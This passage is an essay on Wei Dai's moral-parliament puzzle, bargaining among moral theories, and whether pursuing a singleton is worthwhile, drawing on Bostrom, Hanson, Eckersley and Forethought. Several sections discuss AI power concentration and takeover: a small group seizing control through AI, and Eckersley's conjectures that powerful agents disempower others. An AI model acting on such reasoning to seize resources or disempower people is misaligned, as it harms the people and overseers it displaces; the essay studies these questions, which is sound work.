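Delegates in a moral parliament could make the same trade with votes. Some care a great deal about "astronomical waste", the value lost when the universe's resources go unused. While a vast universe still seemed possible, they would have traded their votes in small universes for more votes in large ones. The best current estimate is that the universe is small, so those delegates have lost the bet. Delegates who care little about astronomical waste should now control Dai's parliament, but he found that he still cared about it.

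Dai asked whether he should act as if the delegates had made the deal. Updateless decision theory, which he helped develop, suggests that he should, because under it agents follow the policy they would have chosen before seeing the evidence. He also asked whether his delegates should make such deals from now on, since the size of the universe is still uncertain.

The agent of 2010 could make this bet too. Under the square-root function, almost all the value lies in the singleton scenario, so that function's delegate would trade all their say over what the agent does without a singleton for more say over what the agent does with one. In the 99 cases out of 100 without a singleton, the agent would then follow only the log function, however much their credence in the square-root function later rose.

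### Should old bargains bind?

One reader of the sequel thought a parliament should make only deals that respond to later discoveries and not give away power unconditionally. Another pointed out that both sides want the unconditional deal. Eve's delegates always want Tom's to have less power, and Tom's will accept having none in a small universe if they gain enough in a large one.

Another reader replied that Tom and Eve can enforce a bet, but a single person may be unable to keep one. Someone who learned that the universe was vast might not be able to devote much more of their life to the far future, because great sacrifice can ruin a person's ability to work. If one side could never have kept its part of the bet, the other side has no obligation to keep its own. The same reader thought that ordinary reasoning already explained much of the effect, since a philanthropist who learns that the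 universe is small should give less to the far future even without a deal.

Perhaps the parliament is a bad model of how people think or ought to think. Dai said the puzzle had made him more sceptical of it, but he didn't think abandoning it would help much. A method that forbids trades between theories will sometimes choose an option that at least one theory considers worse than an alternative and none considers better. He also wondered whether there was any right way to handle moral uncertainty. An ideal version of oneself would already know the correct values and just say what they were.

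Dai later allowed, in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, that a total utilitarian might have reasons to reject the argument. But in a 2019 forum thread started by richard_ngo, he still called the problem a central open one for the moral parliament and for moral uncertainty generally, and found it strange that philosophers had written so little about it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper did not seem to address it, and Ord had told him that the forthcoming book with MacAskill and Bykvist had nothing particularly relevant.

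Dai raised the puzzle again under Plant's post in 2022. The commenter who had discussed the oracle agreed that, on the obvious version of internal bargaining, the "dead hand" of a person's past evidence would govern them. To avoid this, the commenter proposed that a person should consider themselves bound only by contracts that their sub-agents would have made in the past if they had had today's evidence.

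This rule frees Dai from the bet. If Tom's delegates had known the universe was small, they would never have agreed to give up their votes in small universes. But the rule cancels *every* bet on a fact once the person learns it, because the loser would never have agreed knowing the result. Delegates who understood this would not bet in the first place, and both sides would lose a trade they prefer to no trade. A narrower rule could cancel only the bets that rested on poor evidence and keep those lost by chance, but that distinction is hard to apply here because the size of the universe was fixed all along and the 50% reflected only ignorance.

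The rule could also prevent the trade Ord proposed in 2010. Suppose the square-root delegate gives up their say in 99 later decisions to get Project A, and the agent then learns that no singleton will form. Had the delegate known this, they would have given up nothing for Project A, so the contract no longer binds them and they get their votes back. The delegate would get them back almost 99 times in 100. The log delegates could foresee this, and would either refuse the trade or insist on receiving their side of it first.

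## Does the puzzle give a reason to want a singleton?

The puzzle gives a reason to want a singleton only to someone who already thinks a singleton would serve them well. People easily confuse whether a singleton is likely, whether it would be good, and whether anyone should put effort into it. Dai stipulated the likelihood and the value, and asked only about the effort.

Someone who thinks, as Bostrom did, that a singleton will probably form and could be terrible would have good reason to influence what kind forms, but perhaps no reason to make one more likely. Dai's question covered both kinds of work, although Project A only raises the probability. Under the square-root function, making the singleton 0.1% better for the agent would be worth as much as Project A. If the chance of a singleton were 50%, a 0.002% improvement would be enough to match Project A.

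### What would a singleton do?

Dai's 1-in-5-billion figure assumed that a singleton unable to merge everyone's values could still serve one person picked at random. Tim Tyler, one of his readers, found this wildly unrealistic. He thought the most likely singleton was a powerful world government, and governments don't try to merge everyone's values or devote their country's resources to the wishes of a randomly chosen citizen. Another reader pointed out that almost all the utility of Project A came from the chance of becoming dictator of the universe. That utility disappears if no government would ever hold the draw.

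Dai replied that the only reason a singleton would refuse to hold the draw is that it could do better. If people's utility grows more slowly than their resources, everyone would prefer equal shares to the draw. With the square-root function, an equal share is worth about 70,000 times as much as a ticket. So he saw no reason to assume the agent would do worse without the draw.

This works for a singleton that wants to serve everyone. But Bostrom's definition also covers dictatorships and machines that care nothing for people, and these would have no reason to share. Such a singleton could arise if a single person or small group took over using unconstrained control of sufficiently powerful AI, as Stefan Torges warns in *Paths to extreme power concentration* (November 2026). Torges works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

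On Dai's scale, a singleton's indifference to the agent hardly matters. Even if most possible singletons would leave the agent with nothing, Project A would still be the better choice if the chance of getting a singleton that held the draw were above about 1 in 450 million, because the square-root function makes the prize so large compared with anything the agent could own at home.

The possibility of a hostile singleton matters much more. Neither of Dai's functions can represent a singleton that keeps the agent alive to torment them, because both measure only how much the agent owns. If a hostile singleton could harm the agent as much as a friendly one could help, Project A would be worthwhile only if a friendly one were more likely. If a hostile one were more likely, the same enormous stakes would give the agent a reason to prevent a singleton.

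### Does the rest of the universe count?

The reader who dismissed the draw also objected that Dai had given the universe beyond the solar system no value unless a singleton formed. The reader calculated that this would require valuing other people about 10^32 times less than oneself. But someone who wouldn't let a million others die to save their own life can't be discounting those others by even a factor of a million.

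Dai answered that a typical egoist wouldn't apply the same discount to everyone. They might value the rest of the universe at, say, a billion times their own life, still far too little to make Project B better. The reader then lowered the implied discount to about 10^23, apparently dividing 10^32 by Dai's billion, and complained that the calculation only obscured how bizarre its assumptions were.

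Dai's arithmetic is sound. If the agent's own life is worth what their starting share is worth on the square-root function, a billion such lives are worth about 4.5 × 10^42. The draw is worth 2 × 10^50, about 45 million times as much. He is also right that someone can care more about a million strangers than about themselves without caring a million times more about a million million of them. But this makes the agent peculiar, because their concern for others levels off at a billion lives while their desire for possessions keeps growing until they own everything.

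Dai thought that an altruist would have a completely different utility function but would probably still choose Project A. Such an altruist might value resources in proportion to their quantity, whoever holds them. Project B gives this person about 2 × 10^−47 of the universe. Project A is therefore the better choice if a universe under a singleton is better than Hanson's frontier by more than about 2 × 10^−42 of what the universe could be worth. If the frontier is better by a similar margin, Project A is harmful. Hanson thought that the frontier's inhabitants could find value and happiness, so an altruist can't assign their universe a value of zero. The altruist has to decide whether a singleton would be good, a question Dai's egoist largely avoids because the frontier gives the egoist nothing.

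### Uncertainty and lock-in

Uncertainty about values is also a reason to worry about lock-in, a state in which a set of values or institutions becomes very hard to change for a very long time. By definition, a singleton can defeat any threat to its supremacy, so it could also defeat anyone trying to correct its values.

Dai did not discuss lock-in in his 2010 post. Later work on lock-in shares a subject with his puzzle, but the post seems to have had little direct influence on that work. No academic work is known to cite the post. LessWrong's page on moral uncertainty lists it with 13 points and 31 comments, while Dai's 2014 sequel has 120 points.

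The case against a singleton is that its mistakes could last. Someone who is 90% confident in each of ten independent moral judgements has a 35% chance of being right about all ten. A society that can change its mind may correct the errors, but a singleton that builds all ten judgements into its institutions may not. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) similarly warns that even if everyone agreed on a moral system tomorrow, we should not hardcode it into AIs and perpetuate it. It proposes guiding an AI by an automated moral parliament instead, though this would not guarantee a good result. If nobody could change the number of seats each theory held, the parliament would lock in today's credences instead of today's values.

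Dai's agent avoids most of this danger because more negentropy is better under both utility functions. The agent can take the universe first and find out later which function is theirs. The danger arises when the values an agent might have differ on what to do with the universe.

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley 2019) connected moral certainty with domination. Philosophers have proved that some sets of principles that each seem compelling together rank possible populations in a circle, so no single ranking can satisfy them all. Eckersley therefore recommended that powerful systems use uncertain objectives, such as probabilities over rankings. This reduces the conflict but can't eliminate it. If the circle has four steps, at least one principle must have a 1-in-4 or greater chance of being violated.

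Eckersley then conjectured that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will disempower others in all or almost all cases. A second conjecture was that powerful agents that are uncertain of their objectives will not do so, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

Dai's puzzle suggests that the second conjecture is less reassuring than it seems. An uncertain agent that follows Hanson's method pursues its combined utility function as single-mindedly as if it had always been certain. The exception is also broad, because anyone who competes with Dai's agent for negentropy threatens both of its possible objectives. Being unsure which objective is right therefore gives the agent no reason to leave competitors alone.

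### Dai's case for a singleton

Competition can also damage values. *Value erosion*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes its definition from Dafoe (2020), who described competition spreading forms of life, such as countries, companies or autonomous AIs, that lock in bad values. Lock-in is therefore possible without a singleton.

Dai made a related argument for a singleton in a later online debate. He worried about value drift, by which he meant change in the values of humanity as a whole, even if no individual's values changed. Some people have values that are hard to convey to an AI, and would want to solve that problem before giving a new system much power. Others think their values are simple, perhaps because they just want to fill the universe with pleasure or care mainly about short-term gains, and they would use each new system at once.

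The cautious would therefore fall behind at every step. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and each new generation of AI gives the hasty group a 10% advantage. After 50 generations, the cautious group has less than 1% of the total. Dai thought this would happen even if the law protected everything the cautious already owned on Earth, because most new wealth would go to others. He believed only a singleton could prevent it. He also feared that the chance to build one might pass, since people with their own superintelligent AIs might be unable or unwilling to merge into a singleton later.

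His opponent in the debate agreed that a singleton could help by blocking dangerous technology. A singleton could also block dangerous biology or explosives, but that doesn't show that it is the *only* remedy. The opponent expected the transition to take years and pointed to a long historical trend towards larger organisations and better coordination. Dai replied that coordination was still poor, since countries hadn't even managed nuclear disarmament, and that economists had found reasons it might remain limited, such as people hiding information from one another.

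The amount of drift that competition causes depends partly on how long the race lasts. Because the universe is expanding, colonists can reach only galaxies within some billions of light years. If caution made a civilisation's probes slower by one part in a trillion, they would be about a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling 10 billion light years. Small handicaps may therefore matter little in space. This doesn't help people who have lost nearly everything before colonisation begins, which is the case Dai described.

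A singleton would not necessarily end competition either. Its departments, companies and colonies could still compete with one another, and a government that suppressed all internal competition might decay. One of Dai's readers argued similarly in 2010 that even if a world government formed, selection and self-organisation would shape events for a long time, whatever the government wanted.

### Time to reflect

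A singleton might restrain competition while people work out what they value. Some philosophers call such a period a long reflection, in which humanity first makes itself safe and then thinks carefully before doing anything irreversible. *For A Deep Reflection* argues for reflecting before private actors' unplanned decisions transform the universe. The reflection need not take very long if AI does much of the thinking. Torges is more cautious in *How long is the long reflection?* (November 2026). He writes that AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming".

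Hanson objects to the control that a long reflection would require. In a passage reprinted in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he notes that small local choices often add up, within a few decades, to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a few specific disasters such as nuclear war. *steven0461's Shortform Feed* adds that a regime would have to keep out influences that corrupt people's reflection while letting in those that improve it. Any intelligence that could tell them apart would already understand human values well enough to take many shortcuts to the answer.

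Dai's recent comments also suggest that time alone won't be enough. He doubts that public deliberation will reliably favour better arguments, because people disagree about which arguments are better. He thinks most people lack the ability and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that competition for status distorts the values they profess. In his view, humanity needs a breakthrough in metaphilosophy (the study of how to do philosophy) convincing enough for everyone to accept.

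In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he argued for pausing AI development now to gain time for such work. A pause needs wide agreement but not a singleton. But if it succeeded so completely that all advanced cultures came to share the same values, they would form a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even without a ruler.

### The case for spreading power

*Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought's interview with Dai, discusses whether a good future needs such agreement or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider full agreement unlikely. They have more hope for partial agreement combined with trade, in which people motivated by the good are a minority and bargain for what they value.

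Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) develops an argument of this kind for distributing power widely. Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations, and doesn't value simulations of other people. Acting separately, they all simulate themselves. If they all agree to fund the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies' worth of something they value a thousandth as much, and so ends up a thousand times better off. A single ruler couldn't make this deal because there would be no other owners to make it with.

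Each person would still prefer to let the others pay. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs fails if one person refuses, while under a contract that needs only 90% of them, people may hold out and hope that others will sign. Forethought therefore favours widely shared power under a government that can tax people to fund the goods they vote for. Such a government would be a singleton if it ruled everywhere. Forethought also allows for a few governments, but it argues against millions of independent states. The case for spreading power is therefore partly about how to organise a singleton. Dai's minimum, a randomly chosen person who controls everything, would be one of the worst ways to organise one.

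The strength of the argument, like Dai's puzzle, depends on how value grows with resources. The table applies Forethought's model to one ruler and to a million people, assuming vast resources. In the first three rows, utility from personal and shared goods grows in the same way, but people give shared goods only a hundredth of the weight they give personal goods. In the last row, people spend 1% of their resources on shared goods whatever the price.

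| How utility grows | Share spent on shared goods by one ruler | By a million people who don't coordinate | By a million people who do |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to resources | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| With the square root | 0.01% | 0.00000001% | 99% |
| With the logarithm | 1% | 0.000001% | 1% |
| Fixed share of spending | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Compared with rule by one person, spreading power among people who coordinate makes an enormous difference on the square-root function but almost none on the log function, to which Dai's agent gives 99% credence. Failing to coordinate is still disastrous on the log function. A single ruler can do better than people who coordinate if people want only a fixed amount for themselves and care very little about shared goods, because the ruler has just one person's wants to satisfy first. With a universe to divide, that advantage would be tiny.

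Forethought notes that fixed shares could result from bargaining between two parts of a person, one concerned with personal goods and the other with shared ones. The choice between Hanson's method and bargaining therefore also affects whether people will spend more on shared goods when coordination makes them cheaper. Those who add up their values will, unless their utility is close to logarithmic, but those who give each value a fixed budget will not.

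Forethought doesn't assume that shared goods would always be good. For example, people might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that trade invites extortion, since someone can threaten to create what others hate to win concessions. Such threats could cancel or reverse the gains from trade.
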